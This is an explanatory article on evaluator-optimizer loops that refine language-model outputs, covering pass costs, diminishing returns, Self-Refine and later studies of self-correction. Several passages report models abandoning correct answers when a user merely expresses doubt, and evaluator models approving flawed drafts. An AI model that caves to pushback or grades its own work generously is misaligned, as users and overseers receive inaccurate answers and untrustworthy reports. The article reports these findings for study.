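# Evaluator-optimizer loops for language model outputs: how many refinement passes help and when to stop

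## How the loop works and what each pass costs

An evaluator-optimizer loop improves text or code that a large language model has written. One call (a single request to the model) writes a first draft. The evaluator, which is either a second call or an ordinary program such as a compiler, scores the draft and lists its faults. The optimizer, a further call, rewrites the draft using that list. One evaluation followed by one rewrite is a pass, and the first draft counts as pass 0. The cycle repeats until the evaluator approves the result or the loop reaches the pass cap, which is the maximum number of passes allowed.

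The name "evaluator-optimizer" comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide published in December 2024, but the 2023 Self-Refine paper had already described a single model criticising and rewriting its own text. According to the guide, two signs that a task suits the loop are that a person's comments demonstrably improve a draft and that a model can write comments of that kind. Literary translation is one of the guide's examples.

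### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), the code that accompanied the guide, consists of three short Python functions and a sample run. The task in the sample run is to program a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The stack must be able to add an item, remove the latest item, and report the smallest item. The time each operation takes must not depend on how many items the stack holds.

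The first draft correctly solves the task by keeping a second stack that records the smallest value so far. The evaluator then receives the task, the draft and its own instructions, which are to judge the draft on three criteria (correctness, running time, and style and best practices). It must return written feedback and a verdict of PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL. To pass, the draft must meet every criterion and leave the evaluator with "no further suggestions for improvements".

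The evaluator rates the first draft NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT. Its feedback is that the core algorithm is correct and efficient, but the code needs error messages when the stack is empty, type hints, documentation and a check for invalid input. One requested change is unnecessary because it concerns a return type that the first draft already declares.

The optimizer rewrites the draft using its instructions, the task, every earlier draft and the newest feedback. The second draft adds the error messages, the documentation and a check that rejects anything other than a whole number. The task never limited the stack to whole numbers, and the first draft would have handled decimals, so the one recorded pass made the code more thorough but arguably less general. The printed log ends without an evaluation of the second draft.

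The example sets no limit on the number of passes. Its loop begins with `while True` and ends only when the verdict is exactly PASS, so NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT and FAIL both trigger another pass. A reviewer can nearly always find one more suggestion, so the strict condition for PASS makes a long run likely even when the code was right from the start. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) warns that the loop can become expensive, with minor complaints leading to minor changes long after quality has levelled off. It advises developers to set a maximum number of iterations and a quality threshold before they begin. The company's current product version of the loop has a built-in limit of 3 iterations by default and 20 at most, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*.

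### Four design choices

**One model or two.** The stack example uses the same model for both roles, with different prompts. Such a loop is self-refinement if it has no outside check (a compiler, a test suite, a checklist or a person). Designers can still separate the roles by controlling what each call receives. In the product version demonstrated in *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), the evaluator runs on the same model as the writer but starts each round with a fresh context containing only the checklist and the finished document. Nowicki and Bhat say this is because a model grading its own work in the same conversation does not reopen a source it has already cited.

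A second model may make different mistakes, but that doesn't guarantee that revision will improve the answers. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) paired GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, and the two models' errors differed on about 30% of the test items. Repeated revision still brought no sustained improvement when each model worked from the other's answers.

A single verdict on three criteria does not show which of them failed, or whether a rewrite fixed one and damaged another. Nowicki and Bhat's evaluator instead checks a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars against a seven-item checklist and gives a verdict on each item. The first draft met five items. It lacked a figure for demand charges (utility fees based on peak power use) and cited a news article for an operator's losses, where the checklist required an official filing. The first rewrite added the figure but cited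 a press release attached to a filing, so it met six. The second cited the annual report itself and met all seven.

Separate scores make an evaluator's errors easier to find but do not prevent them, and the last verdict was still generous. The quotation cited for the operator's loss is the heading of a financial table and contains no loss figure. The checklist also asked for the operator's most recent report, but the run, in May 2026, used a report on 2024.

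**Latest draft or full history.** In the stack example, the optimizer sees all earlier drafts but only the newest feedback, and the evaluator sees only the newest draft, so neither can check whether new feedback contradicts old feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) instead gives the model the full conversation at each of up to 10 steps. A full history lets the optimizer avoid repeating a failed repair, but it uses more tokens, as calculated below.

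A loop that stops on approval returns the approved draft, but one that reaches its pass limit first returns its latest draft, which may be worse than an earlier one. A keep-best rule avoids this by returning the highest-scoring draft. It requires scores fine enough to rank drafts and one extra evaluation, because a loop that ends on a rewrite leaves its last draft unscored.

The rule also depends on an evaluator that can tell better answers from worse ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, describes a simpler, related rule in which the model answers KEEP or CHANGE before a revision can replace the original. Across 1,319 school arithmetic problems, the model OLMo-3-7B kept its first answer, explicitly or by default, on 1,301. The rule prevented any harm, but the extra call did not improve accuracy, with 533 answers correct both before and after it.

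### Sources of feedback, from weakest to strongest

Published loops differ most in where the criticism comes from. The order below is rough, since a careful reviewer can give better feedback than a poor test suite.

1. **The same model, rereading its answer in the same conversation.** No new information enters, and whatever misled the model the first time is still in view.
2. **The same model or another one, in a fresh context.** The evaluator does not see the author's reasoning, but it still judges by reading alone.
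3. **A model with a checklist.** Someone has written down what the draft must contain, so omissions become visible. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default, and they recommend criteria that force it to produce evidence, such as a specific figure or a page it has opened.
4. **A compiler or a linter** (a program that checks code against style rules). The verdict is repeatable and nearly free, but code can compile and still give wrong answers. Anthropic advises developers to use such tools in place of a model evaluator wherever they exist.
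5. **A test suite.** Tests run the code and identify the input on which it failed. The loop in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* returns the verdict of LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. That verdict distinguishes compile errors, crashes, wrong answers and breaches of the time or memory limit. Behaviour that no test covers stays unchecked.
6. **A person who knows what the work is for.** A person can notice a requirement that nobody wrote down, which is why Anthropic still calls human review crucial for code that passes its tests. It is also the slowest and dearest source.

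Experiments sometimes use an oracle label, the known correct answer, to decide when to stop the loop. Deployed systems have no such label, so results that depend on one overstate what the loop would achieve in practice.

### Calls, tokens and seconds

Each pass adds two calls, one to evaluate the draft and one to rewrite it. With the first draft included, a loop of k passes makes 1 + 2k calls, so one pass takes three calls, three passes take seven, and ten take 21. A run that ends with the evaluator approving the draft makes one more call, for the final evaluation. Some designs use more calls per pass. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses three a round, in which the model extends its reasoning, criticises it and corrects it, and it runs eight attempts in parallel. At its standard setting of four rounds, one mathematics problem takes 104 calls.

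Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, with separate prices for input and output. Let P be the length of the instructions and task, D the length of a draft and F the length of the feedback, and assume for simplicity that these stay constant. If each call receives only the latest draft, an evaluation reads P + D and a rewrite reads P + D + F. The totals are:

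- input: P + k(2P + 2D + F)
- output: D + k(D + F)

Both grow in proportion to k. If both roles receive all earlier drafts and feedback, the output is unchanged but the input becomes:

- input: (1 + 2k)P + k(k + 1)D + k²F

This input grows roughly with the square of k because each new pass processes everything before it again. In the stack example, only the optimizer receives old drafts, so the total input falls between the two cases, but it also grows with k².

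This example uses a report of 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), 1,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens of feedback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the preceding release, at its lowest effort setting, produces 55 output tokens per second after a wait of 2.27 seconds. At that speed, including the wait, a draft takes about 39 seconds and an evaluation about 11, so a pass takes about 50 seconds.

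| Passes | Calls | Input tokens, latest draft only | Input tokens, full history | Output tokens | Cost, latest draft only | Cost, full history | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | $0.09 | $0.09 | 39 s |
| 1 | 3 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 4,500 | $0.24 | $0.24 | 1 min 29 s |
| 3 | 7 | 20,500 | 35,500 | 9,500 | $0.54 | $0.66 | 3 min 9 s |
| 5 | 11 | 33,500 | 83,500 | 14,500 | $0.85 | $1.25 | 4 min 49 s |
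| 10 | 21 | 66,000 | 291,000 | 27,000 | $1.61 | $3.41 | 8 min 59 s |

Three passes cost about six times as much as the first draft alone. In short loops most of the money goes on output, so rewriting the whole draft on each pass adds more to the cost than including the history. If each rewrite returned only a changed quarter of the report, a three-pass loop would save 18 cents, while dropping the history would save 12. Switching to Claude Opus 5.5, for which Anthropic charges half as much per token, would halve every cost in the table.

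Caching removes most of the extra cost of long histories. The provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. For Fable 5.2, cached tokens cost $0.20 per million, a fortieth of the normal input price. Storing text carries a surcharge, which is 25% on Anthropic's rate card for the related Mythos 5.1. If the same surcharge applies to Fable 5.2 and each role's conversation only grows at the end, the cost of the ten-pass loop with full history falls from $3.41 to about $1.64, within a few cents of the loop that keeps only the latest draft. A program that reorders or edits the history between calls loses the discount.

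Discounts lower the price of a loop but don't make it faster. Each rewrite has to wait for an evaluation to finish, so the times add up, whereas independent drafts can all run at once. Six fresh drafts would cost the same as three passes and take only as long as one draft, but there must be some way to choose among them. Anthropic's fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price, so three passes would take 75 seconds at best and cost $1.09. Loops whose calls use tools take far longer than the times in the table. Nowicki and Bhat's charger brief took 12 minutes 56 seconds for two passes and a final evaluation, with 31 searches and page fetches by the writer alone.

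### Diminishing returns and the answers that get worse

The marginal gain of a pass is how much it improves on the previous pass's result. Returns diminish when that gain shrinks from one pass to the next, even if it never reaches zero. The cost of a pass does not shrink with the gain. At 15 cents a pass, the cost per point rises from 1.5 cents to 15 cents when the gain falls from ten points to one.

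*PiLLar* (2026), a system for matching the columns of pivot tables, shows the usual pattern of diminishing returns. On three of its four data sets, accuracy rose clearly over the first two iterations and very little from the third to the fifth, and its developers set the default at two. On the fourth, accuracy was already 100% before any refinement, so the extra passes used compute without improving it.

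Such curves plot an average, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. The net change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers made right minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of questions. Zhang recorded both counts for a single revision without any outside check. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 arithmetic answers and broke 31, so its total of correct answers fell only from 1,220 to 1,216.

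Revision can also break many correct answers even when the overall gain is large. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 percentage points on the same problems because revision repaired 381 answers and broke 44. Those 44 were 19.1% of the answers the model had right at the start.

Zhang's formula for the net change shows why the harm grows in importance as accuracy rises. If A is the share of answers correct before the pass, R the share of wrong answers that the pass repairs and H the share of right answers that it breaks, then:

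net change = (1 − A)R − AH

Llama-3.1-8B began with only 17.4% of its answers correct, so it had many to repair and few to break. Its repair rate was 35.0%. A model that began at 80% with the same repair and break rates would lose about 8 points in one pass. At 65%, each pass would repair about 12 answers in every hundred and break about 12 others, so accuracy would stay flat.

Real accuracy curves are also noisy. Bilal and colleagues varied the number of rounds on a set of competition problems, with eight parallel attempts by the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 25.0% after two rounds, 27.5% after three, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, or one problem in forty, so the apparent peak at four rounds is a difference of only two problems. To tell whether another pass is safe, a developer has to count repaired and broken answers separately, on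 a set large enough for both counts to be reliable.

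## Self-Refine, 2023: one model criticises and rewrites its own text

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a single language model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, with no outside check or extra training. The paper provides an early set of pass-by-pass measurements. Researchers still compare newer methods with Self-Refine, and *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints some of its main results as a baseline.

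### The algorithm

The loop has three prompts, one each for drafting, feedback and rewriting. With x for the task, M for the model and ‖ for joining texts end to end, the steps are:

- first draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
- rewrite: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

After each round of feedback, the program returns the current draft if a stop condition is met. Otherwise, the model rewrites the draft. The condition varies by task and is either a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a score. The evaluator reads only the newest draft, while the optimizer reads the full history of drafts and feedback.

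The experiments allowed at most four iterations. That number appears to include the first draft, which would leave at most three refinement passes. The published curves end with the third rewrite, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, count seven model calls for the loop, one for the draft and two for each of three passes.

All three prompts were few-shot, meaning they contained worked examples of the step. The examples in the feedback prompt taught the model to write comments that were "specific", identifying the phrases in the draft that need to change, and "actionable", proposing a concrete step that would probably improve the draft. In one of the paper's illustrations, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback identifies the loop as the cause of the slowness (specific) and recommends the formula n(n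 + 1)/2 (actionable), which the rewritten program computes in a single line.

### Results on seven tasks

Madaan and colleagues ran the loop with three OpenAI models on seven tasks. In the dialogue task, the model writes the next reply in a conversation. In constrained writing, it writes a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given words, and in sentiment reversal, it rewrites a review to give the opposite verdict. The other tasks are to make code easier to read, invent an acronym for a title, speed up a slow program and solve school arithmetic problems. Each cell below gives the score without the loop, then the score with it.

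| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Constrained writing | 16.0 → 39.7 | 2.75 → 33.5 | 4.4 → 61.3 |
| Sentiment reversal | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Code readability | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code optimization | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
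| Mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The rows use different units. The mathematics scores are the percentage of problems solved, and the code optimization scores are the percentage of programs made faster. The dialogue scores are shares of a vote between the first reply and the refined one, so they add up to 100 for every model. GPT-4's 25.4 and 74.6 mean that the refined reply won about three times in four, not that it was three times as good. In constrained writing, a sentence wins only if it makes sense and covers more of the given words than its rival.

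Part of this work used GPT-4 in place of human raters. Its preferences correlated with human preferences at 82% for sentiment reversal, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms, so the acronym scores are the least reliable of the three.

Self-Refine barely improved results in mathematics because the evaluator rarely found errors. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of cases. It therefore criticised at most 6% of answers, while about 25% were wrong, so it missed at least three quarters of the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues explain that an arithmetic mistake can occur in a single line of an otherwise consistent argument, and that the consistency misleads the model. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points. Huang and colleagues later found that refinement without outside help lowers accuracy on reasoning problems.

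Refinement produced one large gain in mathematics. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the worked examples with plain instructions, refinement raised ChatGPT's solve rate from 22.1% to 59.0%. The model answers each problem by writing a short Python program, and 71% of the first programs lacked the statement that returns the result, although the instructions asked for it. Much of the gain came from adding that statement rather than from correcting the mathematics. Refinement did not help when the first program was already valid.

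The loop also needs a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could write first drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when given correct feedback from outside, it tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation. The larger Llama-2-70B improved on all four tasks that Madaan and colleagues gave it.

### Gains pass by pass

For three of the tasks, Madaan and colleagues scored the draft after every pass and averaged the results over the three models. Constrained writing has two rows because they changed its metric between the preprint and the conference version. The new metric also uses GPT-4 to judge whether the sentence makes sense.

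| Task | Pass 0 | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Marginal gains | Share of total gain from pass 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimization | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 5.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 74% |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.7 | 34% |
| Constrained writing (preprint) | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 11.3, 6.4, 3.0 | 55% |
| Constrained writing (conference) | 12.1 | 26.1 | 39.6 | 46.1 | 14.0, 13.5, 6.5 | 41% |

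Code optimization comes closest to the usual picture, in which the first pass brings most of the improvement. Its second pass adds less than a fifth of what the first did. But the third pass adds as much as the second, so we can't tell from the curve where the gains would stop. The last column gives shares of the total gain after three passes, so every share would be smaller if a fourth pass had added to that total.

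A caption in the Self-Refine paper gives code optimization and sentiment reversal as the tasks where most of the gain comes in the first iterations. Madaan and colleagues' NeurIPS poster uses the same two tasks to illustrate "Diminishing Gains". The sentiment figures don't fit this pattern, because the first of the three passes brought about a third of the improvement, as an even split would, and the second brought slightly more than the first.

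The sentiment curve is also the least reliable of the three. The main results, averaged over the three models, give 8.0 for the first draft and 36.6 for the refined one, but the pass-by-pass table starts at 33.9 and ends at 36.8. First drafts were evidently scored differently in the two tables. For code optimization, the averages match the pass-by-pass table exactly, at 22.0 and 28.8.

In constrained writing, how quickly the gains shrink depends on the metric. The second pass adds slightly more than half as much as the first under the preprint's metric, but nearly as much as the first under the conference metric, which would give a developer no reason to stop after one pass. Across all four rows, a cap of two passes would have kept between 76% and 87% of the three-pass gain, with the smallest loss in code optimization and the largest in sentiment reversal.

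Acronyms did not improve steadily with each pass. A rewrite could improve one quality, such as ease of spelling, and damage another. In a severe case, from the sample run on the *Self-Refine* code page, the model had to name a paper called "Using language models of code for few-shot commonsense", and the evaluator scored each proposal out of 25 across five criteria. The first draft, CLoCK, scored 21. The first pass changed it to CMNSC, which is unpronounceable and scored 10. The second pass produced COMMIT, which also scored 21.

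A cap of one refinement pass would have returned CMNSC, because the basic algorithm always returns its latest draft. For such tasks, Madaan and colleagues had the model score each quality separately and used the scores to choose the output, which is a keep-best rule. That rule would have prevented this run from returning CMNSC, but it could not have chosen between the other two drafts. The scoring was also lenient, since COMMIT received full marks for its relation to the title even though its expansion ends in "Intuitive Training", which the title does not mention.

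### Specific, generic and no feedback

To find out how much the criticism itself contributes, Madaan and colleagues also ran the loop with generic feedback, such as a request to make the code more efficient. In another version, the model received no feedback but could still rewrite its output.

In code optimization, ChatGPT scored 23.9 without any loop, 24.8 when it rewrote its program without feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 27.5 with specific feedback. Rewriting without feedback therefore achieved a quarter of the 3.6-point gain, and rewriting with generic feedback achieved more than half. Scores for acronyms written by GPT-3.5 followed a similar pattern, at 48.0 without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback.

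Sentiment reversal was far more sensitive to feedback. ChatGPT's score dropped from 43.2 to 31.2 with generic feedback and to 0, meaning no improvement over the first draft, with none. Without feedback, the model either repeated its text or made changes unrelated to the task.

Madaan and colleagues also read 70 cases from code optimization and mathematics by hand, half of them successes and half failures. In 33% of the failures, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The optimizer applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%. In a third of the successes, the feedback was partly wrong but the rewrite still fixed the problem. For this loop, at least, improving the evaluator would help more than improving the optimizer.

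Another test checked whether the loop wins only because it produces more text. ChatGPT wrote four independent drafts, and human raters preferred the refined output to all four. The comparison slightly favours the loop, because a full run of three passes takes seven calls and the drafts took four.

### What happens when the first prompt states the whole task

Huang and colleagues raised a more damaging objection. The scores alone cannot show whether a loop improved a draft because the model found its own mistakes or because the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt left out.

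Huang and colleagues tested *Self-Refine* on constrained writing. Its original first prompt consisted of ten worked examples, each a short list of words followed by a sentence, and then the long list of words for the task. It never stated that the sentence had to use every word, but the feedback prompt conveyed this by asking which words were missing. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote a new first prompt that asked for a reasonable paragraph including "ALL" of the words. They kept the original feedback and rewriting prompts, and measured the percentage of the given words that appeared in the text.

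| First prompt | First draft (1 call) | After refinement (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the full requirement | 81.8 | 75.1 |

A single call with the clear prompt beat seven calls with the vague one by more than 20 points. Refining the clear prompt's draft then lowered its score by 6.7 points. Huang and colleagues used a June 2023 version of ChatGPT, and with the original prompts (middle row) refinement gained 8.1 points, where the preprint had reported 23. A measured gain can therefore shrink by about two thirds in a rerun with the same prompts.

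Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sample outputs for a list of 30 words. The original prompt produced one sentence about a toddler in a vest, which uses 16 of the words. The new prompt produced a long paragraph that uses 29, all but "rest".

Those samples also show a weakness in the test. The new prompt both stated the requirement and allowed a paragraph instead of a sentence, which makes thirty unrelated words far easier to fit. The old feedback prompt still asked what was missing "from the sentence", so some rewrites may have cut a good paragraph down to a sentence and lost words. Part of the 6.7-point loss could come from that mismatch. But this weakness doesn't make the original gain better evidence for refinement, because a first prompt can allow a paragraph as easily as it can ask for all the words.

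The formula for net change given earlier offers another possible explanation for the reversal if it counts words instead of answers. If the loop adds about 35% of the missing words over the whole run and drops about 16% of those already present, the formula gives both the rise from 53.0 to 61.1 and the fall from 81.8 to 75.1. This fit proves nothing by itself, because two unknown rates can always be chosen to match two results. But it shows that the loop could have behaved the same way in both runs. At those rates, the loop raises coverage when the first draft starts below about 69% and lowers it when the draft starts above that level, and the better prompt moved the first draft from below 69% to above it.

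Constrained writing should have suited self-refinement, because checking whether a text contains a required word is much easier than writing the text. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, class constrained writing among the tasks where verification is easy even without outside information. A few lines of code could do this check without error.

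The same survey extends the objection to two of the tasks with large gains. Kamoi and colleagues found in the released code that the first prompt for dialogue, which listed the desired traits of a reply, defined "Interesting" as a response that is "not interesting". It also asked for a reply that does not encourage further conversation. The feedback prompt then marked replies down for these same faults. The NeurIPS poster omits the "not" from the definition of "Interesting", so its readers would not have noticed the problem.

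In sentiment reversal, the goal was to turn a positive review into a negative one. Some examples in the first prompt only toned the review down, from very positive to positive or from positive to neutral. Every example in the rewriting prompt went all the way to negative, with feedback that called for an extremely negative result. This throws some doubt on the feedback test as well, because when ChatGPT scored 0 without feedback, it was missing both the critique of its draft and the clearest statement of the task.

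Any measured gain per pass may come partly from rereading and partly from instructions that were missing from the first prompt. Only the gain from rereading is a reason to run a loop, because the instructions could go in a longer first prompt. Late instructions can also distort how the gain appears to change from pass to pass. If the feedback in pass 1 adds a requirement, that pass looks unusually productive, and if the model takes in a long list of requirements gradually, later passes look productive too. Huang and colleagues propose putting as much work into the first prompt as into the feedback prompt. In practice, this means copying the evaluator's criteria into the first prompt before measuring anything.

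People often discover what they want only after seeing a draft, so a loop can add requirements that could not have gone into the first prompt. The feedback prompt in *Self-Refine* doesn't do this, because it is written in advance and contains only requirements that its author already knew.

Later models have not reproduced the large gains. On the open-ended questions of *RefineBench* (2025), repeated refinement without guidance changed most models' scores by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Kamoi and colleagues reran the loop on the original dialogue and sentiment tasks with corrected initial prompts, so it is unknown how much of the gains on those tasks would remain.

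## Reasoning problems without an outside check: passes that lower accuracy

The 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues included the rerun of constrained writing as a side experiment, but it was mainly about reasoning. They tested whether a model gives more correct answers after reviewing its own solutions without being told whether they are right. After two passes, every model they tested gave fewer correct answers.

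### Three steps, two rounds

Huang and colleagues used three benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, CommonSenseQA of everyday questions with five possible answers, and HotpotQA of questions that require combining several facts. The models had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question in GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. To save money, the researchers gave the other models a random sample of 200 questions from each of those two sets. All the models answered 100 HotpotQA questions.

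As in any self-refinement loop, the model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again in light of the review. Huang and colleagues allowed at most two passes, or five calls including the first answer. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to "find problems with your answer". They gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 a more balanced instruction, to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect.

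The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In its last column, an oracle label (the known correct answer) decided when to stop.

| Model | Benchmark | Questions | Pass 0 | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | With oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 1,319 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 1,221 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 100 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
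| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 200 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 200 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 100 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 200 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not run |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 200 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not run |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 200 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not run |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 200 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not run |

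The second pass sometimes recovered part of what the first had lost, but it never brought a score back to its starting level. The losses varied greatly in size. GPT-4 dropped from 191 correct answers on GSM8K to 183 and then 178, while GPT-3.5 lost only one correct answer on HotpotQA.

Some of the smaller losses also depend on the prompt. When GPT-4-Turbo only had to verify its answer and explain the verdict, it finished at 91.0 on GSM8K and 83.5 on CommonSenseQA, one question below its starting score on each. That drop is too small to count as harm, but the four extra calls didn't improve accuracy either. With the same prompt, Llama-2 still fell by about 20 points on both benchmarks.

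### What the oracle label does

With the oracle label, a program compares each answer with the known solution and sends only the wrong ones back to the model, which never sees the solution. Correct answers leave the loop at once, so later passes can't damage them, and the score can't fall however poor the model's reviews are. An instruction to find a problem is also never misleading, because every answer sent back has one.

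Such a gain requires little reviewing, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a program crosses out each rejected option on CommonSenseQA and guesses among the rest. Its chance of being right is one in four on the first pass and one in three on the second, so over two passes it corrects half of the wrong answers. Guessing would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9, not far below the 89.7 that the model achieved. It would raise GPT-4's score from 82.0 to 91.0, well above the model's 85.5.

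Guessing doesn't work on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. GPT-3.5 corrected about 35% of its wrong answers there once the label had identified them. Some of those corrections may be luck, because the model ran at a setting that makes its output vary between attempts. Still, the result matches Self-Refine's on arithmetic, where scores also rose once an outside source had identified the wrong answers.

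Labels have the same effect in newer experiments. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started at 21% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Told only when its answer was wrong, it reached 61% or 67%, depending on the correction method. A majority vote over ten of its answers, which needs no label, reached 31%.

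### Right answers made wrong

Without the label, a pass lowers accuracy whenever it changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell 37.7 points after the first pass, so the pass must have changed at least about half of the model's right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the wrong options, which often have some connection with the question, so a model checking its answer for problems can easily switch to one of them.

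On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of problems over two passes. It changed about 330 answers and ended with about 16 fewer correct answers than it started with.

GPT-4 started with a high score on GSM8K, so a review could repair only nine wrong answers but could break 191 right ones. Zhang gives full counts for a similar case, in which Llama-3.1-70B answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. The model repaired 122 of its 349 wrong answers, or 35%, and broke 159 of its 2,921 right ones, or 5.4%. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points despite the much higher repair rate, because the model had far more right answers to break than wrong ones to repair.

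A revision can reach the right answer even when the review behind it is wrong. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a host invites 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first removed the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave $18. In its review, it identified the 0.75 figure as the mistake, although the question states that figure, and then calculated the correct $24.

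### Debate against voting

Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The original debate experiment used 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues repeated it with the same prompts on all 1,319 test problems, using three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. They compared debate with self-consistency, which draws independent answers and returns the most common one.

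| Responses | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

Debate scores well above the 76.7 of a single answer, but below a vote among the same number of independent answers. A vote among three answers already achieves most of debate's gain. Using three more responses for a round of debate adds 0.7 points to the three-answer vote, while using them as independent answers adds 2.8. A second round of debate adds nothing.

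Later work on debate supports this. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly beats voting on average, with many of its wins and losses cancelling out. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions fell as agents debated for more rounds before voting.

### Doubt, and the wording of the review prompt

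An instruction to find problems implies that there are some. The FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect of such a hint. A model answers a classification question, such as a multiple-choice item. A simulated user then expresses doubt about the answer without adding any information about the question, and the model confirms or changes its answer. Across 67,640 conversations with ten models, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

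The wording of the doubt made a large difference. After "Are you sure?", answers changed in 27% of conversations and accuracy fell by 8 points. Adding "I don't think so" before the question raised those figures to 57% and 23 points.

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because about 88% of its original answers were right. A model can therefore have some ability to detect its errors and still become less accurate when it revises its answers.

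A model can change its answer without changing its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model, under repeated pushback, keeps a correct chain of reasoning but still gives a wrong final answer. The evidence comes mainly from Qwen3 models.

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues respond to Huang and colleagues. They argue that the biased wording and the sampling temperature caused the decline in the 2023 experiments. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had run at a temperature of 1.

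Their argument about temperature concerns the moment when the reviewer chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". If the model gives one verdict the probability α at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it gives that verdict with probability:

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

A model that assigns "correct" a probability of 80% will return "incorrect" one time in five at a temperature of 1, about one time in seventeen at 0.5, and never at 0. Low temperature removes accidental reversals, but it can't help when the more probable verdict is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's self-correction deteriorated as temperature rose, while GPT-4's hardly changed. They suggest that GPT-3.5 tends to state its verdict before its reasons, while GPT-4 tends to give its reasons first.

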